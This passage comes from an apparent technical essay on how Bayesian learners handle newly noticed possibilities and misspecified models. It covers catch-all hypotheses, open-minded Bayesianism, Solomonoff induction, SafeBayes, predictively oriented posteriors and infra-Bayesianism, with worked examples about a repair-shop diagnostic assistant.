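The argument in the middle row applies to awareness growth, but its requirement is very weak. Suppose someone is evenly divided over whether Jan is on the left or the right. If she becomes aware of two kinds of left-winger, she will lower her probability for "left" to 5/12. If she becomes aware of two kinds of right-winger, she will raise it to 7/12. She has no reason for either change, but they average to 1/2, which satisfies the requirement. And if we see only the change that happened, we can always invent another that would have balanced it.

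Only Gallow's argument, in the bottom row, gives a strong result. When a learner refines its possibilities without learning anything, its old credences still have the highest expected accuracy, as calculated from those credences, so it should keep them. This rules out moving to a credence of 1/4 in each of Jan's four possible positions, a move Pettigrew considers rational. The argument fails for expansion because it would have to average over all the possibilities, and the old credences no longer cover them all.

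Pettigrew concludes that these arguments bind a learner only while its prior retains its authority. He thinks that several different priors can be rational on the same evidence. Yours has authority over you only because it is how you see the world, and no rule of rationality obliges you to keep seeing it that way. Finding out that your list of possibilities was incomplete can make you stop seeing it that way. The effect is usually local. For example, hearing of a new political position may unsettle your views about Jan but not your estimate of how many white rhinos survive. Unexpected evidence can have the same effect, but less often, because people have usually already considered that they might receive it.

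In some cases of expansion, keeping the old credences is a mistake, because they would have you accept a set of bets that can lose money overall but can't make any. Suppose you give credence 1/3 each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative, and then realise that she might be a leftist. By your old credences, £1 is a fair price for a ticket that pays £3 if she is a liberal, and likewise for the other two positions. If you buy all three tickets, you break even if she holds any of the old positions and lose £3 if she is a leftist.

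One objection is that a learner who may drop its prior at will can change its credence in rain for no reason, even though keeping some single credence throughout would have been more accurate whether or not it rained. Pettigrew replies that the learner can no longer change its earlier credence, the same point that limited Rooyakkers's argument.

Pettigrew says there are no norms for when a prior should lose its authority, only a rough description of when it tends to. This happens when you realise that, had you known of the new possibility from the start, you would have begun with different credences and so would now hold different ones. A program won't realise this by itself, so someone has to decide beforehand when it resets a credence, and Pettigrew's description is a reasonable place to start. One way to apply it is to record where each number in the prior came from. A credence that the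 designer set by dividing probability evenly over a list is a candidate for resetting when the list changes, while one based on a count of a thousand repairs usually isn't.

### A place for the cause nobody has thought of

The assistant could prepare for expansion by reserving some credence. The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested that scientists reason relative to a limited list of seriously proposed hypotheses, which grows as people propose more. He called the hypothesis that nothing on the list is true the *catch-all*. If the assistant gives the catch-all a credence of 0.1, its credences in A, B and C fall to 0.45, 0.225 and 0.225, and it can later use some of the 0.1 for a wiring fault.

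The difficulty comes with the first piece of evidence. To update, the assistant needs the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and there is no telling how probable a raised temperature is if the cause is something nobody has thought of. The catch-all is a disjunction of all the unlisted hypotheses, so its probability for a reading is an average of theirs, weighted by credences that nobody has. Writing x for this unknown probability and using the earlier figures for raised temperature, the new credence in B is

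$$\frac{0.225 \times 0.8}{0.36 + 0.1x}$$

This lies between 0.39 and 0.5, depending on x. The ratios among A, B and C don't depend on x, so the problem seems mild for one reading. It is worse if the assistant has recorded a long pattern of readings that has a probability of only 0.001 under each listed cause, because its credence in the catch-all could then be anything from 0 to 0.99. The value of x matters most when the listed causes predict the readings poorly, which is when a catch-all would be most useful. A designer could stipulate x, for example by treating every reading as equally likely, but the assistant would then be testing the hypothesis that its readings are random.

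Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed Shimony's idea into what they call *open-minded Bayesianism*. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) describes several versions. In the "vocal" version, the learner carries the catch-all's credence and the unknown x through every calculation as symbols. Sterkenburg and de Heide doubt that this makes sense, because if the catch-all's credence has no definite value, there is no fact about whether it is large enough to give a new hypothesis a credence of 0.2.

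The "silent" version states all credences on the assumption that one of the listed hypotheses is true. When a new hypothesis arrives, the learner can give it any credence and scales the others down, as in reverse Bayesianism. Wenmackers and Romeijn worry that with this much freedom, the old evidence may have no influence on the new hypothesis.

Their "hybrid" version deals with this. The learner ignores the catch-all in everyday updating, but when someone proposes a new hypothesis, it gives that hypothesis a prior from the catch-all's share and recalculates its credences using all the past evidence. Suppose the wiring fault gets 0.05 of the catch-all's 0.1 and gives the puzzling pattern of readings a probability of 0.2. Multiplying the two gives 0.01, compared with a total of 0.0009 for A, B and C. The assistant's credence in a wiring fault, given that one of the four is the cause, is therefore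 about 0.92. This seems a sensible response to a new hypothesis that explains the readings much better than the old ones.

### When new hypotheses keep coming

If the true hypothesis is one of the finite or countable list that an ordinary Bayesian learner considers, and has positive prior probability, then with probability 1 the learner's predictions of the next observation approach the true probabilities. Wenmackers and Romeijn did not examine whether an open-minded learner has the same guarantee once someone has proposed the true hypothesis.

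The learner converges on the truth if new hypotheses eventually stop arriving, because it then becomes an ordinary Bayesian with a fixed list, as De Heide (2021) explains in *Bayesian learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes the joint work with Sterkenburg. If false hypotheses keep arriving forever, however, all of Wenmackers and Romeijn's versions can fail to converge.

A simple example shows this for the silent version. Suppose a learner is predicting tosses of a fair coin, and "the coin is fair" is already on its list of hypotheses. Every so often someone proposes a new hypothesis under which the next toss is certain to land heads, and the learner gives it a credence of 0.6. Each time, the learner's probability for heads is at least 0.6, so its predictions never settle at 0.5.

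The hybrid version may not prevent this. The catch-all has limited credence, but the prior that each new hypothesis needs shrinks so fast as data accumulate that the credence may never run out. This is because people usually propose a hypothesis after seeing the data and can make it fit them perfectly. After ten tosses, the fair-coin hypothesis gives the exact sequence a probability of 1/1024, while a hypothesis tailored to the sequence gives it a probability of 1. If the fair coin was the only other hypothesis, the new one needs a prior of just 0.0015 to reach a posterior of 0.6. After twenty tosses, it needs a prior of about one in 700,000.

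Sterkenburg and de Heide's remedy is a *forward-looking* learner. It limits the priors of new hypotheses as the hybrid version does, but it also stipulates that each new hypothesis assigned the past data the same probability as the learner itself did. Old evidence then neither helps nor hurts a new hypothesis, which can gain credence only from later data. They prove that this learner converges to the truth once the true hypothesis is among those it considers.

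To keep this guarantee, the forward-looking rule has to add the wiring fault with a credence of about 0.05 instead of 0.92, however well it explains the past month's readings. A shop that has to repair the machine today would do better with the hybrid version, at least if the wiring hypothesis is simple and electricians already use it elsewhere. The forward-looking rule is much safer if a program generates thousands of hypotheses to fit whatever has just happened. Neither version distinguishes between these two kinds of hypothesis, though a designer could.

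### An agent that enlarges its own model

Open-minded Bayesianism starts once a new hypothesis has been supplied from outside, and Sterkenburg and de Heide deliberately do not address how anyone comes up with it. *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (Innes, Lascarides and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that gets new concepts partly from an expert and fits them into its model.

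Their example is a barley farmer who has learned over several harvests which seed and fertiliser to use. One year much of the crop comes out deformed. A neighbour explains that a fungus that spreads in hot weather caused this, and that fungicide would prevent it. The farmer had no concept of the fungus and didn't know that applying fungicide was an option, and planting more barley was unlikely to reveal either.

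The agent represents its problem as a *decision network*, a diagram of variables, some of which the agent controls, with arrows showing which depend directly on which. The network also includes a probability table for each variable the agent doesn't control and a function that scores how good each outcome is. The agent acts, sees the outcome and its reward, and sometimes gets advice from the expert, whether or not it asked. It translates each observation or message into a partial description that the true network must satisfy. For instance, "Fungus affects the yield" means that the network must have a variable for fungus and a dependence between it and the yield. The agent then revises its network to fit everything it has seen or been told.

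Many networks would fit, since one can always add irrelevant variables. The agent therefore adds a variable or a dependence only when the evidence requires one, and it changes as little of its existing model as it can. The second principle resembles reverse Bayesianism, except that the agent may give up old conclusions about what causes what, or which outcomes are valuable, if new evidence conflicts with them.

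Learning about fungus also leaves gaps in the agent's records. It can infer that it never applied fungicide in earlier seasons, because Innes and colleagues assume that it can't perform an action by accident. But it can't check which of those harvests had fungus, so it has to treat those values as missing.

In simulations on randomly generated problems, the agent converged on the best policy even when it began without variables critical to success. A comparison agent that wasn't required to account for every possibility its evidence had revealed did worse. These results depend on an expert who knows the true problem completely and always gives sincere, competent and relevant advice. The agent's initial list of variables may be incomplete but contains no mistakes, and each problem involves a single round of decisions. A mechanic who suggests a wiring fault may be wrong, and the assistant would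 then need some way to drop the idea.

### Commitments made before the awareness came

The farmer loses nothing by changing his policy when he hears about fungus, because his plans don't affect the fungus. But a learner can lose by changing its policy when other agents can predict how it will respond to a new idea. *Open-minded updatelessness* examines this problem for *updateless* agents, which choose a policy from their initial standpoint and stick to it whatever they later observe. The essay's practical concern is that advanced AI systems might rush to commit themselves before they have thought of everything that matters.

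Its example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Alice's opponent moves first, but he can predict her policy perfectly and chooses his best response to it. Suppose Alice gets 1 if only he swerves, 0 if both do, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. If her policy is to dare whatever happens, he will foresee this and swerve, so she commits to that policy.

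Alice hasn't considered that some opponents are crazy and dare regardless. If she sees her opponent dare, this possibility occurs to her. Suppose she decides that she should have given it a prior probability of 0.3. Under that prior, always daring is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3. Swerving once she has become aware of crazy opponents is worth −1, so an open-minded Alice swerves.

An ordinary opponent can also foresee this. He will dare so that Alice thinks of crazy opponents and gives way. She then gets −1, whereas an Alice who refused to reconsider would have got 1.

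The essay defines two properties that one might want in such an agent. The first is that it follows the policy that would have been best in advance, judged by the prior it now thinks it should have had. The second is that no opponent can profit by making it aware of something. Alice can't have both, because the ordinary opponent exploits her if she reconsiders, and if she refuses, she follows a policy that is much worse by her own revised prior. This game shows that the two properties can conflict, although in many decisions they don't.

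*Open-minded updatelessness* favors the policy that is best in advance, and the example supports this. If Alice had known about both kinds of opponent from the start and given the crazy kind a probability of 0.3, she would also have chosen to swerve, and the ordinary opponent would have taken advantage of her in the same way. Swerving means losing to him but avoids crashing into the crazy kind, so it is the better policy if 0.3 is about right. The problem is worse if the opponent can influence that probability. If an agent divides its prior evenly among the possibilities it has heard of, anyone could get it to swerve by describing enough kinds of reckless driver.

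## When no available hypothesis is true

A repair shop can keep adding causes to its assistant's list and still never add the right one. As long as the right one is missing, the assistant conditionalizes over false hypotheses, and its credences in them must sum to 1. The theorems often used to defend a Bayesian learner's prior assume that the truth had some prior probability. Without that assumption, they don't show that enough evidence will correct the prior.

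### What the convergence theorems promise

Consider a learner that predicts the tosses of a coin. It has a finite or countable list of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to every finite sequence of tosses. If hypothesis i has prior w<sub>i</sub> and gives the sequence x probability μ<sub>i</sub>(x), the learner's own probability for x is

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\, \mu_i(x)$$

Its forecast for the next toss is the probability of the longer sequence divided by the probability of the sequence so far. If the true hypothesis is on the list, these forecasts converge on the true probabilities. This is the guarantee that an open-minded learner can lose. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, derives it from a theorem David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. The theorem requires *dominance*, which means that the learner assigns positive probability to every event that has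 positive probability under the true hypothesis. Any hypothesis on the list with a positive prior meets this condition, because ξ(x) is always at least w<sub>i</sub>μ<sub>i</sub>(x).

The same theorem explains the *merging of opinions*. If two learners give positive probability to the same events, each is certain that their forecasts will converge. De Heide notes that this is why people usually think the choice of prior matters little, as long as learners agree on what is possible.

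Suppose the coin is fair and the learner considers chances of heads of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. It starts out thinking 0.5 a thousand times less credible than 0.6. Each toss adds about 0.02 on average to the natural logarithm of the odds favouring 0.5 over 0.6, so closing the gap takes about 340 tosses. If the learner had started out thinking 0.5 a trillion times less credible, it would take about 1,350. This is more useful to a learner with a long run of similar data than to a shop that has to repair a machine after five readings. If the learner had given 0.5 a prior probability of zero, no number of tosses would have raised it.

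### Why a larger prior cannot always help

The natural response is to add more hypotheses, which could include every hypothesis whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. There are only countably many programs, so each of these hypotheses can have a positive prior, and the learner will converge whenever the data come from a computable process.

No program can carry out this learner's calculations. Hilary Putnam gave the argument in 1963 to criticize Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a general logic of induction. Given any program that outputs a probability for the next toss, we can build a sequence by running the program at each step and choosing an outcome to which it gives a probability of 1/2 or less. This sequence is computable, since generating it only requires running the program. But the program never gives the actual outcome a probability above 1/2, however long the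 sequence runs. So no computable predictor converges on every computable sequence.

The defeating sequence can be very simple. Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k heads in n tosses. If each toss lands on the side with the lower probability, and ties go to tails, the tosses alternate forever. The first forecast is 1/2, so the first toss is tails. That lowers the probability of heads to 1/3, so the second toss is heads, which returns the forecast to 1/2. Despite this regularity, the rule never gives the outcome that occurs a probability above 1/2. A designer can add "the tosses alternate" to the hypotheses, but the enlarged program has a defeating sequence of its own.

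Putnam's argument doesn't show that nature will ever produce such a sequence. The danger is more practical if someone hostile has a copy of the program and controls its inputs.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that seems to escape the argument. The prior probability of a sequence is the chance that a universal computer, one that can run any program, produces output beginning with that sequence when fed random bits. A particular program of n bits is fed in with probability 2<sup>−n</sup>, so sequences that short programs can produce get more probability. Many people regard this as a mathematical form of Occam's razor. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of a sequence's two continuations can add up to less than the probability of the sequence.

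Leonid Levin made the proposal rigorous. He allowed such shortfalls and required only a program whose estimates rise towards each probability, rather than one that calculates it. The resulting class of hypotheses is wide enough to contain a mixture that dominates every member, so Putnam's construction doesn't rule out that mixture.

A forecast is one of these probabilities divided by another, and when two estimates are both rising, their ratio can go up or down. Sterkenburg proves that no program can approximate the forecasts from below either. If one could, a program could generate a sequence by adding heads until the estimated probability of another head passes 1/2, then adding a tail, and repeating these steps forever. The estimate must pass 1/2 eventually each time, because a sequence that continues with heads forever is computable. The predictor would then give heads a probability above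 1/2 just before every tail, so it would fail to converge on a computable sequence, which contradicts the guarantee that made it attractive. Allowing predictors that are even further from being computable doesn't help, because versions of the two arguments apply at every level.

In practice, someone has to stop the approximation and issue a forecast. If a program decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. The choice of universal computer also affects the forecasts, and these differences may not disappear in the long run. Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as Solomonoff's prior. So a defender can't both use convergence to answer the charge that the prior is arbitrary and use approximation to answer the charge that it is useless.

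Solomonoff thought practical systems could treat his prior as a "gold standard" to approach. Sterkenburg replies that every computable method counts as an approximation to it for some choice of universal computer. The advice to approximate it then amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible. This seems a fair criticism of the prior as practical guidance, though a Bayesian mixture has a separate guarantee about its total loss that holds even if none of its hypotheses is true.

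If no prior suits every situation, a Bayesian can make a more modest claim. Colin Howson compared conditionalization to deductive logic, since the posterior follows from the prior and the evidence, and the learner has to supply the prior as a premise. De Canson (2025), in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume’s Problem*, argues that this position fails by its own standards because nobody can justify conditionalization independently of the priors. Misspecification gives one reason to share that doubt. Greaves and Wallace's theorem supports conditionalizing only as judged by the learner's own prior, and if that prior puts all its weight on false hypotheses, doing well in its judgment may have little to do with being accurate.

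### Certainty about the closest hypothesis

To see where a misspecified learner ends up, one needs a measure of how far a hypothesis is from the truth. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of a hypothesis P<sub>θ</sub> from the true distribution P* is

$$D(P^* \,\|\, P_\theta) = \sum_x P^*(x)\, \ln \frac{P^*(x)}{P_\theta(x)}$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of a hypothesis from the truth is the average amount by which the true distribution beats the hypothesis on the logarithmic score. It is zero only when the two are identical. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that when none of a learner's hypotheses is true, its posterior concentrates, under certain conditions, on the hypothesis with the smallest divergence, or on several if they tie.

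In the simplest case, a learner compares two hypotheses using independent observations. Each observation adds to the learner's log odds the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses assign to it. By the law of large numbers, the average addition approaches the difference between the hypotheses' divergences from the true distribution. If that difference is not zero, enough observations will outweigh the prior.

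Suppose a learner observes flips of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.3 or that it is 0.6, with equal priors. The divergences are 0.087 for 0.3 and 0.020 for 0.6, so the log odds move towards 0.6 by about 0.067 per flip on average, or 6.7 after 100 flips. If exactly 50 of those flips are heads, the odds are about 800 to 1 in favour of 0.6. After 1,000 flips with 500 heads, they are about 10<sup>29</sup> to 1. The learner's credences give no indication that both hypotheses are false.

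Early on, the hypothesis the learner favours depends a good deal on luck. About 14% of the time, 100 flips give 44 heads or fewer, and the learner favours 0.3 instead.

If the two hypotheses are equally far from the truth, the credences never settle. Suppose the coin is fair and the hypotheses are that its chance of heads is 0.4 or 0.6. The log odds then take a random walk, rising by 0.41 after each head and falling by the same amount after each tail. After 10,000 flips they will typically be about 40 away from zero. The learner is nearly certain of one hypothesis most of the time, but occasionally switches to near certainty in the other. An exact tie is unlikely in practice, but a near tie behaves the same way for a long time. If the coin's chance of heads is 0.501, it takes about 250,000 flips for the drift towards 0.6 to become as large as the typical random swing.

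The hypothesis closest in divergence can still get the relevant quantity wrong. If a coin has a 0.45 chance of heads and the learner again allows only 0.3 and 0.6, the divergence is slightly smaller for 0.6, so the learner eventually becomes certain that heads is more likely, when in fact tails is. In some cases, though, the closest hypothesis is right about what matters. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) mentions a large family of models in which it has the correct mean even though the model is wrong in other ways.

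Even then, the learner may be far too sure of its answer. Suppose the assistant estimates an average temperature from readings that it believes have a standard deviation of 1, when the real standard deviation is 2. Its estimate will approach the true average, but its 95% intervals will be half as wide as they should be. They will contain the true average only about 67% of the time, however many readings it takes. If the real standard deviation is 10, this coverage falls to about 16%. Wu and Martin cite a general theorem by Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart showing that the actual coverage of such intervals can be arbitrarily far below the stated level.

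### A regression that gets worse with more data

Berk's conditions matter because in some fairly ordinary problems, a Bayesian learner spends a long time moving away from the closest hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen demonstrated this with simulated data in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014). The learner had to predict a number from up to 50 inputs, using a weighted sum of some of them plus random noise. It didn't know in advance how many to use.

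For each data point, the simulation tossed a fair coin. After tails, it drew the inputs at random and set the output to 0.1 times the sum of the first four, plus noise. After heads, it set all the inputs and the output to exactly zero. The learner's hypotheses wrongly assumed that the noise was equally strong everywhere, but one of them used the right four inputs with the right weights. That hypothesis was the closest to the truth in divergence and gave the smallest squared error.

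Standard Bayes favoured models with many irrelevant inputs rather than the line it should have found. It predicted poorly and underestimated its own errors. The points at zero caused the problem, even though they lay exactly on that line. When every data point had the same noise, standard Bayes did very well, and raising the maximum number of inputs from 50 to 100 made no noticeable difference. When the noise assumption was false, it recovered only at large sample sizes, and it needed more data with 100 inputs than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that it might never recover with an unlimited number of inputs, but they don't prove it.

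Grünwald and van Ommen explain this by a phenomenon they call *hypercompression*. A Bayesian forecast averages over many hypotheses, and the average can achieve a better logarithmic score than any single hypothesis. In this case, many complicated models agree near zero and disagree elsewhere, so their average is confident near zero and uncertain elsewhere, which is roughly how the noise behaves. Conditionalization therefore favors these models because together they imitate a pattern that none of them can represent alone. Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that this is not a problem for someone who cares only about the logarithmic score. It becomes a problem when the learner has to state a single best prediction or say how large its errors will be.

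Their remedy is to make the learner respond less strongly to each observation. It raises the probability of the data to a power η, called the *learning rate*:

$$P_{\text{new}}(\theta) \propto P_{\text{old}}(\theta) \times P(x \mid \theta)^{\eta}$$

A learning rate of 1 gives standard conditionalization, and a rate of 0 ignores the evidence. To choose a rate between them, the *SafeBayes* algorithm runs through the data in order at several rates. At each step, it computes the expected loss from predicting the next observation with a single hypothesis drawn at random from the current posterior. It then selects the rate with the lowest total loss. Because it scores hypotheses individually, a set of bad hypotheses doesn't score well just because the average of their predictions is good.

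In one experiment with 100 data points, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4. With the false noise assumption, it generally needed about twice as many data points as with a correct model, which is reasonable when half the points carry almost no information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than standard Bayes. Grünwald and van Ommen call their false-noise experiment "evilly chosen" and say that further study is needed on whether real data cause the same trouble. Still, the setting is much less contrived than earlier examples of this kind.

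A lower learning rate wouldn't help the learner in the coin example. With a rate of 0.1, the learner needs 1,000 flips instead of 100 to reach odds of 800 to 1, but it still becomes certain of 0.6. In the supplement to their published paper, Grünwald and van Ommen confirm that some misspecification problems can't be handled by SafeBayes or by other learning rates.

### Updating on losses

If every hypothesis is false, it seems odd to ask how probable each one is. Pier Giovanni Bissiri, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker proposed in 2016 that the learner should instead ask which setting θ of its model would lead to the smallest average loss. Their *generalized Bayes* rule is

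$$P_{\text{new}}(\theta) \propto P_{\text{old}}(\theta) \times e^{-\eta\, \ell(\theta, x)}$$

where ℓ(θ, x) is the loss from using θ when the observation is x. If the loss is the logarithmic score, −ln P(x | θ), this is the learning-rate formula again. With other losses, the learner doesn't need to assign a probability to the data at all. For example, the assistant could estimate the typical life of a bearing by absolute error without any view on how bearing lives vary.

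Bissiri, Holmes and Walker defend the rule by requiring *coherence*, meaning that updating on two observations in sequence must give the same result as updating on both together. The exponential has this property because multiplying the factors for two observations adds their losses. The rule also gives the distribution that best balances low average loss on the data against closeness to the prior, where η sets how much weight the loss gets. This justifies the rule for someone who already wants to minimize that loss and accepts the prior as a starting point, but it doesn't show that the resulting numbers are degrees of belief that anything is true.

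The difficulty is choosing η. Suppose the assistant thinks a bearing typically lasts either 10 or 12 weeks, with equal credence, and then sees one last 11.5 weeks. The losses are 1.5 and 0.5, so with η = 1 the odds become about 2.7 to 1 in favour of 12. If the shop had recorded the lifetimes in days, the losses would be 10.5 and 3.5, and the odds would be about 1,100 to 1. Multiplying a loss by a positive constant doesn't change which setting is best, so the loss function alone can't determine how fast to learn.

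Wu and Martin compare four ways of choosing the rate from data. SafeBayes minimizes a running prediction loss. Holmes and Walker's method matches the information the learner would expect to gain if the model were correct. Simon Lyddon and colleagues match the spread of the posterior to that of a resampling procedure. Nicholas Syring and Ryan Martin adjust the rate until the learner's intervals have roughly their stated coverage, which they estimate by repeatedly resampling the data. In the temperature example, a rate of 1/4 would double the intervals' width and restore the 95% coverage.

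All four methods worked well in some of Wu and Martin's simulations, but in others the misspecification was too severe for any of them. Syring and Martin's method tended to have the best coverage, as expected, since it is the only one of the four designed for coverage. Ryan Martin co-developed that method and also helped carry out the comparison. Someone who cares about squared error might prefer a different learning rate.

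Another option is to put a prior on the learning rate η and learn it by ordinary Bayesian methods. Grünwald and van Ommen tried a version of this and found that it didn't slow the learner down nearly enough. All of these methods also estimate the right rate from past data, and a rate that suits last year's readings may be wrong for a new kind of input that nobody anticipated.

### Posteriors that aim at prediction

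Both standard and generalized Bayes concentrate belief on the best single hypothesis, so the coin learner ends up certain of 0.6. It could do much better without any new hypotheses. If it kept fixed weights of 2/3 on 0.6 and 1/3 on 0.3, its forecast would be exactly 0.5.

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, propose a method that finds such weights. Let S(P, x) be a proper score for forecast P when x happens, with lower scores better, and let P<sub>Q</sub> be the average of the hypotheses' forecasts under weights Q. Generalized Bayes, applied to such scores, chooses Q to minimize

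$$\frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \int S(P_\theta, x_i)\, dQ(\theta) + D(Q \,\|\, \text{prior})$$

The new method moves the average inside the score:

$$\frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} S(P_Q, x_i) + D(Q \,\|\, \text{prior})$$

The number λ controls how much the data count relative to the prior. With enough data, the prior term matters little. The table shows what each method then minimizes in the coin example. The penalties are expected logarithmic scores per flip.

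| Weight on 0.6 | Average of the two hypotheses' penalties | Penalty of the averaged forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| 2/3 | 0.736 | 0.693 |
| 1/3 | 0.758 | 0.714 |
| 0 | 0.780 | 0.780 |

The middle column is lowest when all the weight is on 0.6. The right-hand column is lowest at 2/3, where the learner predicts as well as someone who knows that the coin is fair.

McLatchie and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with enough data, their method predicts strictly better than generalized Bayes whenever some average of the hypotheses beats the best single one. If some average matches the truth exactly, its forecasts converge to the truth. If one of the hypotheses is true, the two methods perform almost equally well. They also tested the method on a regression in which one coefficient switched at random between 2 and −2. Its posterior reflected both values, whereas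 generalized Bayes handled the switching badly.

They also argue that this kind of uncertainty is closer to what scientists mean by "uncertainty". When measurements of the universe's expansion conflict with the standard cosmological model, collecting more of them doesn't make cosmologists more confident in the model's best-fitting settings, even though an ordinary posterior would keep narrowing.

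One drawback of this method is that its weights aren't credences in the hypotheses, since nobody should have a credence of 2/3 that a fair coin has a 0.6 chance of heads. The weights are closer to the shares of the data that each hypothesis describes best. The method also lacks the coherence that Bissiri, Holmes and Walker required, because the learner needs the earlier data, as well as its old weights and the latest observation, to calculate its new weights. And averaging can't take the forecast outside the range of the hypotheses. If the coin's chance of heads is 0.7, the best available forecast is still 0.6, and the learner will again put nearly all its weight on that hypothesis.

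Work in 2026 has focused on making these posteriors usable. *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (2026) derives an approximation that is easier to compute and applies it to spatial data, physics simulations and epidemiology. *Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering* (2026) extends the idea to filtering, in which a learner tracks something that changes over time, such as a vehicle's position, from a stream of noisy readings. Most earlier fixes for a faulty filter either used a more elaborate model or gave less weight to suspicious readings. The newer approach keeps the original model and adjusts the uncertainty so that the filter predicts well. This helps when engineers know the model is wrong but not how. However, the 2025 theorems cover data from a single unchanging source, so they guarantee nothing if the kind of input suddenly changes.

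### Checking the model from outside

In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2013), Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argue that Bayesian updating works only within a model, and that finding out whether the model is any good is a separate activity. A statistician fits a model, works out what data it predicts, compares these with the actual data, and revises the model if they don't match. The decision to revise isn't an application of Bayes' theorem, and they don't think it needs to be.

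A common way to do this is a *posterior predictive check*. The statistician uses the fitted model to simulate new data sets and sees whether some feature of the real data would be unusual among them. The coin learner that is nearly certain of 0.6 expects about 60 heads in 100 flips. If 0.6 were right, 50 or fewer heads would come up only about 3% of the time, so a result that low is a reason for suspicion. After 1,000 flips, the learner expects 600 heads with a standard deviation of about 15, so 500 heads is more than six standard deviations too low. As the learner becomes more certain, the check usefully gives stronger evidence against its model.

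But a check only detects problems in the features someone chose to examine, and unanticipated evidence is likely to be unusual in ways nobody chose to check. Suppose the learner is certain that the coin is fair, and the tosses alternate between heads and tails. Half the tosses are heads, as expected, so counting heads reveals no problem. Counting the switches between heads and tails would reveal it, since 100 tosses would contain 99 switches instead of about 50, but someone would have to think of counting them.

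A check can also be too lenient if it uses the same data the model learned from, because the model has already adapted to that data. Holding back some data for the check avoids this but leaves less to learn from.

Strict Bayesians make a more basic objection: data can count against a model only if some alternative explains them better. On this view, the statistician who rejects the coin model because of the 500 heads is relying on an unstated hypothesis that the chance is near 0.5, and should state it and give it a prior. That is good advice when the alternative is obvious, but otherwise the only one available is the catch-all, which doesn't give the data a definite probability. An advantage of Gelman and Shalizi's approach is that it can signal a problem with the model without a specific alternative.

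For an automated system, the hard part is deciding what to do after a check fails. Gelman and Shalizi describe the practice of skilled people, who can respond to a failed check by thinking of a better model. The assistant needs a rule. If it switches models whenever a check fails, it has a threshold like Ortoleva's, and someone who knows the threshold may be able to exploit it. If it builds a new model to fit the data that failed the check, it may overfit. Alerting a mechanic, if one is available, may be the most sensible response.

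### Sets of distributions

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in a series of posts in 2020, is an attempt to represent ignorance within each hypothesis. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can be definite about one part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, the hypothesis "Part A causes 40% of faults" contains every distribution that agrees with that figure, whatever probabilities it assigns to B, C or the wiring. The hypothesis is true if the real distribution is anywhere in the set.

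A learner with a single hypothesis of this kind chooses the policy π whose expected utility U is best in the worst case:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{H}}\ \mathbb{E}_P[\,U(\pi)\,]$$

With several hypotheses, the learner averages their worst cases, weighted by its prior. The hoped-for guarantee is roughly that, if the real environment belongs to one of the sets and no early mistake is irreversible, the learner will eventually do about as well as the best policy for that set's worst case. It needs only one hypothesis that gets some useful part of the world right, whereas an ordinary Bayesian needs one that describes the world completely.

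Updating is less straightforward than it looks. Suppose the shop knows that A causes 40% of faults and that B or C causes the rest, but not how the rest splits between B and C. The assistant has to order part A or part B in advance, and ordering the right part is worth 1. If the cause is C, the manufacturer replaces the whole machine, which is also worth 1 whichever part the assistant ordered. Ordering A is then worth at least 0.4 and ordering B exactly 0.6, so the assistant plans to order B.

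Now a test rules out C. If the assistant conditionalizes every distribution in its set, the probability of A ranges from 0.4 to 1 and that of B from 0 to 0.6. In the worst case, ordering A is worth 0.4 and ordering B is worth nothing, so the assistant changes its plan and orders A. This is the same kind of reversal that made Ortoleva's agent exploitable. Kosoy and Appel avoid it by attaching to each distribution the expected value of the outcomes the evidence has excluded. When the assistant counts the value it would have got if the cause had been C, ordering B is still worth 0.6 in the worst case and ordering A is worth 0.4, so it keeps to its plan.

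With the resulting procedure, what the learner does with the evidence depends on its utilities and on payments it can no longer receive, so the procedure isn't an update rule in the usual sense. It gives no single answer to how probable B is now. Whether the assistant in the example should order B is also debatable, because the new machine is no longer a possibility and, for all the assistant knows, B never causes faults.

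A more familiar worry is that worst-case reasoning makes the learner too cautious. Suppose the hypothesis is that each coin flip has some chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.7. The learner then values a bet that pays 1 on heads at only 0.4, its worst-case average payoff. If the coin is fair and the bet costs 0.45, the learner refuses it every time and gives up an average gain of 0.05 per flip. A narrower set of distributions would allow bolder choices but is more likely to leave out the true one. The set of all distributions always contains the true one, but the bet's worst-case value is then zero, so the guarantee is worthless.

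The designer therefore still has to make assumptions about the world, although they can be weaker than those of a complete probability model. The method is most attractive to the repair shop when the shop has good records about some faults, none about others, and a strong reason to avoid the worst outcomes. If a wiring fault makes even the 40% figure wrong, the real distribution lies outside the set, and the guarantee no longer applies.

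## Guarantees that hold for any sequence of data

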